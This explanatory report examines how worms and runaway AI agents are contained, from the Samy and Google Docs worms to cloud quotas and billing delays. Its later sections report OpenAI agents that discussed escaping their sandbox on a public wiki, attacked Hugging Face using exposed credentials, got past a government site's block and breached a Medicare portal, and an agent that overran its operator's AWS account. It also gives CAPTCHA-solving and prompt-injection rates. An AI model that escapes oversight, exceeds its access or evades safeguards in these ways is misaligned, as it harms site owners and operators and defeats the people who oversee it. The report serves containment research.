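A new outbreak sometimes leads people to remove an older worm. According to the ICIR slides, about 80 percent of the remaining Code Red II infections disappeared when Blaster arrived in 2003. People repairing or replacing computers because of Blaster probably removed the older worm too. Somebody released Code Red II again that October.

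## The Samy worm and the limits of the web

The Samy worm was a short script, a program that a web page gives to a visitor's browser to run. Its copies were stored in members' profiles on the social network MySpace, and it did not infect their computers. Samy Kamkar, who was 19, put the first copy in his own profile just after midnight on 4 October 2005. About 20 hours later, more than a million profiles contained a copy.

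MySpace let members decorate their profiles with web code and used a filter to remove scripts, but the filter missed Kamkar's. In this kind of flaw, called cross-site scripting, a site passes one user's code to other users' browsers, which run it as though it came from the site.

### One site with one login

According to *Spectator*, a Microsoft Research study by Livshits and Cui, the script ran in the background when a member viewed an infected profile. It made the viewer's browser add Kamkar as a friend, write "but most of all, samy is my hero" on the viewer's own profile, and copy the script there too. MySpace accepted the changes because the viewer had already logged in, and one login covered everything a member could do on the site.

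Most people who opened an infected profile while logged in could catch the worm, so unlike Code Red, it did not have to search for victims. MySpace had 32 million members and 9.5 billion page views in September 2005, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*. That is about ten views per member per day.

Kamkar later published a log of the friend requests he received, roughly one for each infected profile. He had 221 after eight hours, 6,373 at 1:30 p.m. and 917,084 at 6:20 p.m., so the number doubled about every 40 minutes that afternoon. *Cross-Site Scripting Worm Floods MySpace*, a post by DJ_Vegas on the technology site Slashdot, gives the final pace as 1,000 users every few seconds, which agrees with the log.

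At that pace, each copy made about one more copy an hour, fewer than Code Red's 1.8. Samy infected more victims in total because it had far more potential targets. A million profiles were only about 3 percent of MySpace's membership, so the worm still had plenty left to infect. Five more doublings would have taken a little over three hours and could in principle have reached every member, though many probably logged in too rarely to catch it that day.

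MySpace may already have capped the number of friend requests an account could send each day. According to a message in the WebApp Sec mailing list's *myspace hack* (2005), the site had started doing this because of bots. This is weak evidence, because the message's writer had at first mistaken the worm for one of those bots. Such a cap could not have contained Samy anyway, because each infected account sent only one request, to Kamkar. A limit on profile edits would also have failed, because the worm had to change each profile only once.

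### How MySpace and Twitter ended their worms

MySpace took the site offline, removed the script from members' profiles and fixed its filter. This worked because every copy was on servers that one company controlled. Samy's enormous friends list also exhausted the site's resources, and Livshits and Cui write that MySpace was still struggling to serve pages at a normal pace two days later. The overload doesn't seem to have slowed the worm much, since it was growing fast when the site went down.

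Twitter kept its site running when a similar worm appeared in April 2009. Each repair stopped the version then circulating, but the worm came back three times in modified form. Michael Mooney, a 17-year-old, had written it to promote his website. Biz Stone, one of Twitter's founders, wrote on the company's blog that the first wave compromised about 90 accounts and the second about 100, and that staff had deleted almost 10,000 tweets that could have spread the worm further.

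Taking Twitter offline might have prevented the later waves, but only if the engineers had used the time to find the remaining flaws. It would also have cut off every user because of, at most, a few hundred infected accounts. MySpace had much less choice about going offline because a million of its profiles were infected.

### What browsers block now

Browsers have since gained several protections against malicious scripts, but most would not have affected Samy, because it stayed within MySpace and could spread without stealing passwords.

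The oldest limit is the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since the mid-1990s. It stops a script on one site from reading data on another. Livshits and Cui say it makes worms that spread between sites hard to write, so Samy could spread only among MySpace's members. The policy offered no protection inside MySpace, because the browser treated the worm as part of the site.

Two other protections, HttpOnly and SameSite, would not have stopped Samy. Both apply to cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a logged-in member. Scripts can't read a cookie marked HttpOnly, so they can't steal the login and send it to someone else. Samy didn't need to read the cookie, because the browser attaches it to requests automatically. SameSite can stop the browser from attaching the cookie to requests that come from other sites, which prevents a malicious page elsewhere from making changes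 to a visitor's MySpace account. It would not have blocked Samy's requests, because they all came from MySpace's own pages.

Content Security Policy would probably have stopped the worm. It lets a site list approved scripts, and the browser blocks all others, including any that someone has hidden in a profile.

| Protection | Status | Effect it would have had on Samy |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | Always on | Kept it on MySpace |
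| HttpOnly cookies | Optional since 2002 | None |
| SameSite cookies | Optional since 2016, default in Chrome since 2020 | None |
| Content Security Policy | Optional since about 2011 | A strict policy would probably have stopped it |

Each site therefore has to switch on and configure the one protection suited to stopping a worm like Samy, a Content Security Policy. In 2024 about 19 percent of websites had one, according to the HTTP Archive's yearly survey, the Web Almanac. Roughly nine in ten of the policies that restricted scripts still allowed scripts written directly into the page, which removes most of that protection. Site owners allow them because many older pages depend on them. Google could turn on SameSite for all Chrome users because relatively few sites broke, but it still paused the change for some months in 2020 to avoid disrupting essential services during the pandemic.

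### Spectator's measured containment

Livshits and Cui tried to contain such worms without knowing which flaw the worms used. Their system, Spectator, sits between a website and its visitors and adds an invisible tag to any upload that contains web code. If a person views a tagged page and then uploads something, Spectator links the new upload to the old one. Ordinary posts form short chains, while a worm forms long ones as it passes from person to person. When a chain includes more than a set number of different internet addresses, Spectator blocks all further uploads descended from the same source.

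They tested Spectator on a simulated social network whose users visited one another's pages at random. With the limit set at 20 addresses, it flagged the worm after 1,543 uploads. According to Kamkar's log, the real Samy worm passed that number shortly before noon. A system that worked equally well on MySpace would have stopped it at less than a six-hundredth of its final size. Spectator added a few hundredths of a millisecond to each upload.

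The result depends heavily on the low limit. When a worm spreads at random, the longest chain is only about 2.7 times the natural logarithm of the number of infections. That is 20 for 1,543 infections, which matches the simulation, and 38 for a million. To avoid false alarms from chain emails and long discussions, Livshits and Cui suggest limits of 500 for webmail and 1,000 for blogs. In their own simulations, the longest chain was still below 50 after 100,000 uploads, even when a few popular users did much of the spreading, so Spectator would have missed those worms at a limit of 500.

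They also wrote a worm and released it on a real blogging program with five users. The worm produced a chain of five, which Spectator tracked correctly. This tested the tagging but could show little about containment on a large site.

### Puzzles, sign-ups and request limits

An AI agent on the web faces barriers that the Samy worm bypassed by running in the browsers of people who had already logged in. The agent may have to create an account, stay under a request limit, or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Website owners built most of these barriers to stop spam and scraping, so containing a replicating agent would only be a side effect.

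AI agents could already get past many CAPTCHAs in 2025. On Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark with 20 kinds of puzzle, people solved 93 percent and the best agent solved 40 percent. Later that year, the research company Roundtable tested three models on Google's widely used image puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 percent and GPT-5 in 28 percent. GPT-5 did worst largely because its reasoning took so long that the puzzles expired. Newer models have surpassed all of these, so the figures are best read as a lower bound for current agents.

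A failure rate also matters less if an agent can try again. An agent that passes a CAPTCHA 28 percent of the time would have about an 81 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Without a limit on failed attempts, a CAPTCHA therefore mostly delays such an agent.

Some sign-up checks ask only for an email address, which is easy to get, while some cloud companies demand identity documents, a much higher barrier. Wikipedia has a different kind of check: anyone who runs an automated editor needs approval first. In March 2026 its editors noticed that an agent run by Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, was writing articles without that approval, and an administrator blocked it, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. The rule is much older than AI agents, but it was enforced in this case only after a volunteer spotted text that looked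 machine-written. The agent had disclosed on its user page that it used AI, and it admitted that it had not applied for approval.

Request limits mainly catch programs that send requests quickly. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes activity spread over three months. That averages one scan every eight minutes, far below any limit a public website could impose on visitors, although the scans may have come in bursts. A cap on the total number of requests from one source would have been more likely to catch them.

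### Crawler blocking and signed agents

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its service. These programs collect web pages, mostly to train or supply language models. Cloudflare said it wanted to let publishers charge for their content. By early December its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it had blocked 416 billion requests since the change. He didn't say how many got through, so the figure doesn't show what share was blocked.

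A website can block a crawler only if it recognises it. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the search company Perplexity of sending 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million in which it identified its crawler. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare was right, between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests were undeclared.

Signed identities are meant to solve this problem for agents that cooperate. The agent's operator signs each request cryptographically, and the website checks the signature against a key the operator has published. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. Signatures let a site admit a particular company's agents, refuse them, or apply one shared limit to all their requests, however many copies are running. But almost every public site still accepts unsigned requests, so it has to judge a runaway agent that doesn't sign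 by its behaviour.

### Asking before acting

Browsers with built-in AI agents add a check on the user's side by having the agent ask for permission before it buys something or sends a message. When OpenAI launched its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, it reported that the agent asked in 92 percent of tests involving actions like these.

In August 2025, Anthropic tested a combination of safeguards, including these prompts, in its browser agent by hiding malicious instructions in web pages and emails. The instructions took effect in 23.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. If a worm spread by leaving such instructions where other agents would read them, safeguards like these would cut its reproduction number roughly in half, which would end an outbreak only if the number started below about 2.1. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about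 1 percent for a newer model, which would be low enough to contain a much more infectious worm.

Those rates hold only if people read the prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. The rate may be high because most requests are harmless, but someone who has approved the last fifty may not look closely at the next.

### The agents on the German wiki

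OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 offer a test of these barriers outside the laboratory. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved, most of them in May or June. Many of the agents had reached the internet during training or testing in ways the company had not intended, but they were not known to be copying themselves. OpenAI's own systems started each agent, and what spread from one to another was information, such as test answers and ways around restrictions.

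AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit, on 24 May, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In six weeks, agents using 3,700 different names posted 18,000 messages, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Some messages discussed attacking the wiki through cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw that the Samy worm exploited.

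The posts averaged one every three and a half minutes across the whole site, but only about five per name. A per-name limit would therefore hardly have affected them, whereas a site-wide limit would have, because a dormant wiki normally gets almost no edits. No such limit seems to have stopped them. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 edits and reports that nobody noticed until late August. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks.

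Agents used other open sites in the same way. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about one task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and a public log recorded the requests. The university's site evidently kept answering them, or at least logging them.

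### Hugging Face

The most serious incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and the agents searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days in July, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

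The board was on a server inside OpenAI that supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI accidentally erased an earlier version. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The outage led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI's security team took the server offline and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this "had the side effect of clearing the message board". The leaders of the response did not yet realize the board existed.

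This is the clearest case of incidental containment in the series, and it lasted about three days. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the company had trained these agents while the first board was in use. Deleting the messages did not remove what the models had learned about communicating this way. As with the Morris worm, an overload prompted the response.

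In its two reports, OpenAI does not credit a CAPTCHA, a sign-up check or a request limit with stopping the agents at Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that the owners of 14 existing accounts had accidentally exposed, and in its reasoning log it called this a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH". This suggests that getting an account had been an obstacle, but it does not show that any agent had tried to sign up and failed. Agents had also already used other people's accounts there in May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

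Some of the agents' attempts failed. Hugging Face's systems denied one agent's requests for broader access, and someone closed another agent's proposed code change before it reached the live service. Both were controls on what an account may do once inside, rather than limits on visitors.

People ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. He adds up 17,613 recorded actions from the company's report, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents METR counted, if the two counts cover the same activity. A limit on each agent would therefore have had to be very tight to stop the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity in its own network. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, stopped the tests, and had shut down all training and use of the main model by 25 July.

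### Government websites

In one case in June, a government statistics site did at first block an OpenAI agent's request for hospital bed data. The agent kept trying, eventually got past the site's access controls, and downloaded 24 years of data. Forlini reports that its reasoning log contains repeated questions about whether this was ethical. OpenAI did not name the site. The block delayed the agent, but the published account does not give the length of the delay.

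Even less is on record about the Australian Medicare data portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor. It is not publicly known whether an ordinary limit on the portal slowed the agent before it got in.

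Two other attempts failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, describe basic hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada, and found no case in their data where agents obtained anything that was not already public. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the department told the Associated Press its reviews had found no effect on the site or its databases. The attempts most likely failed because the sites did not have the flaw the agents were trying to use. That would be a result of careful programming, and there is no evidence that a quota or a CAPTCHA stopped the agents.

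The disclosures may make ordinary limits look worse than they are. OpenAI began by notifying organisations whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A website whose request limit made an agent give up would not be among them. The evidence would be in websites' logs of refused requests, and hardly any of those are public. The record therefore has one confirmed case in which a block held for a while and none in which an ordinary website limit stopped one of these agents. It also provides no way to count the cases where a limit worked and nobody noticed.

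OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. Thousands of websites therefore no longer have to contain these particular agents, but the block doesn't affect agents that other people run.

### Who else the barriers keep out

Every barrier of this kind also stops legitimate users and programs. Blind people have complained about CAPTCHAs for two decades, and in a 2024 survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, screen reader users again ranked them as the most troublesome thing on the web. Audio versions are hard for many people to understand and useless to those who are both deaf and blind. If agents now solve the puzzles more reliably than some disabled people do, a CAPTCHA can block those people while letting the agents through.

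Agents can also be assistive tools. For example, someone who can't use a mouse may prefer to tell an agent what to buy. After Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that used customers' accounts, Perplexity argued more broadly that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user. Amazon replied that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision on whether to admit them.

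Defenders of the barriers answer that better ones don't have to involve puzzles. A phone or computer can send a cryptographic token as evidence that its owner is legitimate, without revealing who they are, and several browsers and websites already use such tokens. Signed identities would do the same for agents. Government offices could offer their statistics as bulk downloads, so that programs that only need public data don't have to use web pages designed for people.

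These replies are persuasive for large companies' customers but less so for everyone else. A person with an old computer may have no device that can verify them, and a student who writes an agent may not be on any list of approved operators. A few companies would decide which devices and agents count as trustworthy, and Cloudflare would be one of the most important because of its share of the web.

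A small wiki could avoid most of this by requiring approval for new editors, though that would make casual contributions harder. Such a rule would probably have kept the agents off DseWiki. However, the researchers who uncovered the agents' activity relied largely on records that open sites had kept. The wiki preserved the agents' messages, and Cable and colleagues found the attempts on government sites in data from a Portuguese web archive and a public link-scanning service, both also open to the agents.

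## Cloud quotas, identity checks and bills

An AI agent that needs another computer can break into one, as the agents in Air and colleagues' tests did, or rent one from a cloud provider. Renting takes a single request once the agent has access to an account. To open an account, a customer usually gives a phone number and a payment card, and some providers also ask for identity documents. Most services charge after use, so providers check cards mainly to avoid unpaid bills. Providers have lost money to people who signed up with stolen cards and mined cryptocurrency until the payments failed.

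### What a new account can rent

Cloud providers keep quotas low for new customers. The table lists default quotas that the three largest providers published in 2025, measured in virtual processors, the units of computing power they rent out.

| Provider | Ordinary machines | Machines with GPUs | Free or trial account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 5 virtual processors per region | None for the main types | Closes after six months, or earlier if up to $200 of credit runs out |
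| Microsoft Azure | 20 virtual processors per region on many paid plans | Often none | No quota increases; services stop when $200 of credit runs out |
| Google Cloud | Varies between projects | None until the customer asks | 8 virtual processors, no GPUs, no quota increases; services stop when $300 of credit runs out |

The companies give different reasons for these limits. Microsoft's documentation says the default of 20 prevents large deployments for security reasons, so it is a general precaution. AWS's guidance mentions both abuse of its services and customers who accidentally rent more than they need. Google cites fairness and protection from overload. All three also have a commercial interest in not giving scarce GPUs to unknown customers who may never pay.

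For a replicating agent, the GPU default matters most. Zhang and colleagues gave each published model in their tests four large GPUs, so an agent that copies its own weights and needs the same hardware could not start a copy in a new account until somebody approved a quota increase. Their agents on private models needed 32 gibibytes of memory and no GPU. AWS rents a machine of that size with 4 virtual processors, so its default quota allows one copy per region, or 17 across the regions enabled in a new account.

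Established accounts are much less restricted. AWS raises quotas on request and automatically as a customer uses more, and a large company may be able to start thousands of machines. An agent using that company's credentials gets the same quotas. The defaults therefore restrain an agent that has to open its own account far more than one that someone has given access to an existing account.

Request throttling adds little containment beyond the quotas themselves. AWS's published token-bucket limit lets an account start 1,000 machines at once and 2 more each second after that. An account with a high enough quota could therefore start 8,200 machines in the first hour (1,000 + 2 × 3,600).

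### Five servers for a hobby network

In May 2026 an agent with access to its operator's AWS account ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. Lan Tian (2026), a participant in the network the agent was trying to join, described the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. DN42 is run by hobbyists who practise the routing methods used on the internet's main connections. On 9 May the agent posted a request on the project's code site, saying it was "a friendly AI agent" that wanted to build an index of the network. It asked an administrator to register it because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories. It asked for this by the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request.

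According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent nevertheless set up five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent then submitted the same deployment template repeatedly, and each time AWS built another copy of the whole setup.

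A new AWS account gets 5 virtual processors by default, so AWS should have refused the first server, which needed 48. Five servers needed 240. The account must therefore have had a much higher quota, either because the operator requested it or because AWS raised it automatically. AWS also limits the number of deployed templates, but the default of 2,000 per region is far too high to matter here.

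The servers alone probably don't explain the bill. At a list price of about $2.15 an hour each, five would cost roughly $258 a day, so reaching $6,531 in a day would take 25 copies of the setup, with 6,000 virtual processors in total. A quota that high would be surprising in an account whose owner was alarmed by the cost. AWS also charges up to 9 cents a gigabyte for data that leaves its network, and five such servers sending data at full speed could run up the whole bill within hours. Processor quotas don't limit that charge. Lan Tian's write-up has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", meaning outgoing data, and another on "gaslighting" the agent, so some of the people the agent was bothering may have helped to increase the bill.

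The operator shut it down because of the cost. Kelly, who writes for the software company Waxell, quotes the operator's announcement, which gave the reason as "the cost too high and much charges on card". An email to DN42's mailing list gave the total about an hour later, and AWS afterwards reduced it to $1,894.

AWS normally bills monthly, but its customer agreement lets it charge sooner when it suspects fraud or doubts that a customer will pay. That may be why it charged the operator's card within a day. If so, AWS was protecting its own income, and containing the agent was incidental. The charge helped stop the agent only because a person noticed it and understood what it meant. The expiring key would have stopped the agent too, but another week at the same rate would have cost about $46,000.

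As Kelly points out, all of this depends on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator chose to report. Viewing the original request requires a login, and the email is missing from the mailing list's public archive. The figure for the bill therefore comes from one person, who was asking for help with it, although the story is consistent with how AWS charges.

### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

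A financial company's agent lost far more money in far less time. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail. The company had deployed the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. One record contained a corrupted empty value that made the agent's formatting tool fail, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases.

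Nobody had attacked the system. The agent made a little over four calls a second, too few to trigger most request limits, at an average of about $3.33 each. Limiting it to one call a second would have cut the cost to $12,000 an hour, which is still ruinous if nobody checks until the next morning.

### Why a late bill is a poor brake

Most customers track their spending through the provider's billing data, which lags behind actual use. InfoQ reports that the delay at AWS can be up to 24 hours. AWS has to collect usage records from hundreds of services and apply discounts and credits before it can calculate what a customer owes. AWS Budgets, which warns customers when spending passes a chosen amount, uses the same billing data. It can also take actions such as stopping machines or withdrawing permissions, but only after the delayed data arrives.

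A customer's loss in the meantime is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The table applies two delays to the average rates in published cases, including two in which thieves used stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. The accounting agent stopped within the hour, so the later figures in its row are what it would have spent had it continued.

| Case | Average per hour | Spent after 8 hours | Spent after 24 hours |
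|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $270 | $2,200 | $6,500 |
| Three-person agency, stolen keys | $580 | $4,700 | $14,000 |
| Worst thefts of model access, at least | $4,200 | $33,000 | $100,000 |
| Accounting agent, at least | $50,000 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |

InfoQ reports that the agency's usual AWS bill was $10 to $15 a month, so even a budget set far above that would have triggered a warning if the figures had been current. The low end of the third row comes from *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), which reports single-day charges above $100,000. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes total bills in the hundreds of thousands.

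A delayed warning does even more harm when the program replicates. Suppose each copy runs on a machine that costs 10 cents an hour, and the number of copies doubles every hour. Total spending passes $100 after ten hours. If the warning arrives eight hours later, spending has reached about $26,000, with 131,000 machines running. A quota limits spending much more effectively. If each machine had one virtual processor, AWS's default quota of 5 would stop the growth in one region within three hours, and the machines there would cost $12 a day.

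In March 2026 thieves stole a key that METR used to run AI models and consumed $600,000 worth of credits. Nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill like the one that ended the DN42 episode in a day.

### Alerts and hard stops

For ordinary paid accounts, budget tools at all three large cloud providers mainly send alerts, which rely on a person to act. A hard stop would refuse the next request even if no one was watching. According to Google's documentation, a budget doesn't cap spending, and according to Microsoft's, a customer's machines keep running after a budget threshold is passed.

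The companies can build hard stops, since they already stop a trial account's services when its credit runs out. The provider would otherwise bear the cost of further usage, and if its figures are a few hours old, it absorbs the cost of any usage beyond the credit. In a paid account the customer bears that cost, at least until they ask for a refund.

Providers have a good argument against imposing a strict spending cap on everyone. A shop whose website suddenly became popular would go offline when it hit the cap. Stored data also costs money for as long as it exists, so enforcing the cap could mean deleting it. Google lets customers cut off billing for a project automatically, but warns that they may lose data permanently. The argument is weaker against offering an optional cap that blocks new machines but leaves existing data alone. That would have been enough for the DN42 agent if copies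 of its setup caused most of the bill.

Customers can build something close to that themselves. InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate account with a policy that forbids expensive machines, so that a request for one fails at once. It also suggests alerts based on AWS's activity log, which records the start of a machine within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's loss, similarly argues for restricting an agent before giving it any freedom.

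InfoQ concludes that such controls would have led to the requests being refused in both the DN42 and the agency incidents. For DN42, that is probably true of the servers but less certain for the outgoing data. A rule against large machines also doesn't limit the number of small ones, so it needs a quota beside it. Alerts within minutes would help in most of these cases but would come late for the fastest. The accounting agent was spending over $800 a minute, so by the time a warning arrived after five minutes, its owner's bill would have passed $4,000.

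Churchill argues for a limit that the system checks before every paid action. If the accounting agent had been stopped after 200 calls, the loss would have been about $670. Khan's budgets were so cautious because the price of calls was hard to know in advance, but a limit on the number of calls can be set without knowing it. Churchill also thinks the agent should have stopped and asked for help when its tool failed, and should only have been able to propose changes to the accounts. These seem the more basic repairs, since even 200 faulty attempts to write to a live billing database could do damage that a spending limit wouldn't measure.

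He goes too far in claiming that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. A single corrupted record triggered it, and testers routinely feed programs corrupted records to see what happens.

### A loop that AWS does stop

AWS Lambda has had a hard stop for runaway loops since 2023. The service runs a customer's function, a short piece of code, whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. If the function puts a new message in the same queue, it triggers itself. Without the stop, the loop would continue until somebody noticed. Customers had been making this mistake, and being billed for it, for years before the stop was added.

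AWS now attaches a tracking label to events that pass between Lambda and a few other AWS services, and the label includes a count of how many times a function has run in the same chain of events. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the customer. This protection is on by default, but since 2024 customers have been able to turn it off for individual functions, because some write loops on purpose, for instance to work through a long list in stages.

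Three features make this default work where a budget doesn't. Lambda counts events as they happen, without relying on billing data. The threshold is low, because few legitimate designs need a function to trigger itself 16 times. And a customer with an unusual design can exempt one function while keeping the protection on the others, whereas people who needed an exception to the Windows cap on half-open connections had to remove it for everything.

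The accounting agent's loop would have cost about $53 if it had ended after 16 calls. But Lambda's check would not have detected that loop, or the DN42 agent's. The check follows a chain of events only through services that pass the label on, and it can miss a loop that runs through another database or an outside system. An agent that reads an error message, thinks about it and submits the same template again looks to AWS like a customer making a new request.

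The limit also applies to the length of a chain, like the depth limits on sub-agents. If a function sent two messages each time it ran, and the count followed each branch separately, there could be 65,535 runs before every branch reached 16. Lambda's cap on simultaneous runs, by default 1,000 per region and lower for new accounts, would spread those runs over time but would not reduce their number. The runs would cost very little for most functions, but the total could be large for functions that call an expensive AI model.

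### What RepliBench found

The DN42 agent was using its operator's account. To grow beyond the accounts people give it, an agent would have to open its own. The UK's AI Security Institute tested parts of that task in 2025 with a benchmark called *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. These areas contain 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families.

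Models did consistently well on tasks about obtaining computing power, such as navigating a provider's website, and they could start rented machines. They struggled to pass identity checks. They also did worse at installing copies of themselves on new machines and keeping access to those machines for long. The paper concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

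The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 times in 100 will pass about half the time. Ten tries are realistic for a step that is easy to repeat, such as starting a machine. But a provider that has just rejected nine sets of identity documents is likely to have closed the account, so the measure probably overstates the models' ability to pass identity checks.

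The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes a simplified set of self-replication tasks, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that scores on them rose quickly. The Guardian reported that two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether agents have become better at passing identity checks. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so the weakness RepliBench found in early 2025 is poor evidence that identity checks would stop agents today.

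Mandiant has seen criminals build systems that automatically register premium accounts in bulk on commercial AI services. People ran those systems and could supply whatever the software lacked.

### Who has to show identification

American law does not generally require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. The department's proposal, published three years later, would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and to verify the customer's identity. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

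The second part was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in force, but no final rule seems to have followed. Sanctions law still forbids American providers to serve certain people and organisations, which gives them a reason to screen names. Beyond that, providers largely decide how much proof of identity to require, and they require enough to make sure they get paid.

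Some other countries are stricter. Since 2022, India has required cloud and virtual server companies to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details and keep them for five years. Chinese law requires real identities for many network services, so the country's cloud companies verify new customers. The European Union has no general rule of this kind for cloud customers.

An identity check at every sign-up would hinder a program that opens account after account to get a fresh set of quotas each time. The low defaults for new accounts would then limit its copies as a group much more firmly. Providers would also have a real person to contact when a machine causes problems. The check would have made no difference to the DN42 agent or the accounting agent, whose operators were legitimate customers, and it does not stop a thief who uses someone else's key.

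Collecting identity documents, however, costs money and creates files worth stealing, and customers who dislike it can rent abroad. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone for some information, so even a rule limited to foreigners would affect Americans. The 2024 proposal eased part of this burden by allowing exemptions from the identity requirements for providers that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of their machines. Such a programme might work better than identity checks against runaway agents, because it could also catch one running in the account of a customer who had passed every check.

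## Access tokens, app permissions and model services

A program that can't open its own account may be able to use someone else's. Many online services let a user authorise an outside application, such as a calendar tool, to act in their account. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the application sends with each request instead of the user's password. A worm can spread with these tokens only while the service accepts them, and the service can cancel them at any time.

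### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails that seemed to come from people they knew and invited them to open a shared document. The link led to a fake "Google Docs" application that asked for access to their account. When a user agreed, the application sent the same invitation to people in the user's contact list, so, as with the Twitter worm, users spread it without choosing to.

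Google (2017) reported that the worm reached fewer than 0.1 percent of its users and that the company ended the campaign within an hour. Gmail had about a billion active users, so Threatpost estimated up to a million victims. If the worm started from one account and reached a million within the hour, the number of victims doubled every three minutes on average, compared with every 40 minutes for Samy. The real doubling time was probably longer, because a million is an upper limit and the attacker may have started by emailing many people.

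The length of the outbreak is also a little uncertain. According to eWeek, the Google Docs account on Twitter announced an investigation at 1:08 p.m. Pacific time and reported at 3:20 p.m. that the company had dealt with the problem. Google may have posted the second notice late.

The outbreak ended quickly because the fake application could act only with permissions that Google had issued. Google cancelled all of the attacker's permissions, removed the fake pages and applications, and updated its spam filters and its list of dangerous sites. Users did not have to do anything. This caused far less disruption than MySpace's response to Samy because Google could cut off the fake application without taking Gmail offline.

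The worm's speed helped the defenders. The email security company Cloudmark (2017) started marking the messages as spam within a minute of their first appearance, and suggested that a slower attack on selected people might have lasted much longer. In a case like this, a rate limit would reduce the number of victims per hour, but it could also make the worm harder to notice.

### A cap of 100 users

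Eight days after the outbreak, Google tightened the checks on developers who register applications. In July it added a warning for applications it had not verified. Users could click past this warning, which replaced an error page, so for some applications the new screen was less of an obstacle than the old one.

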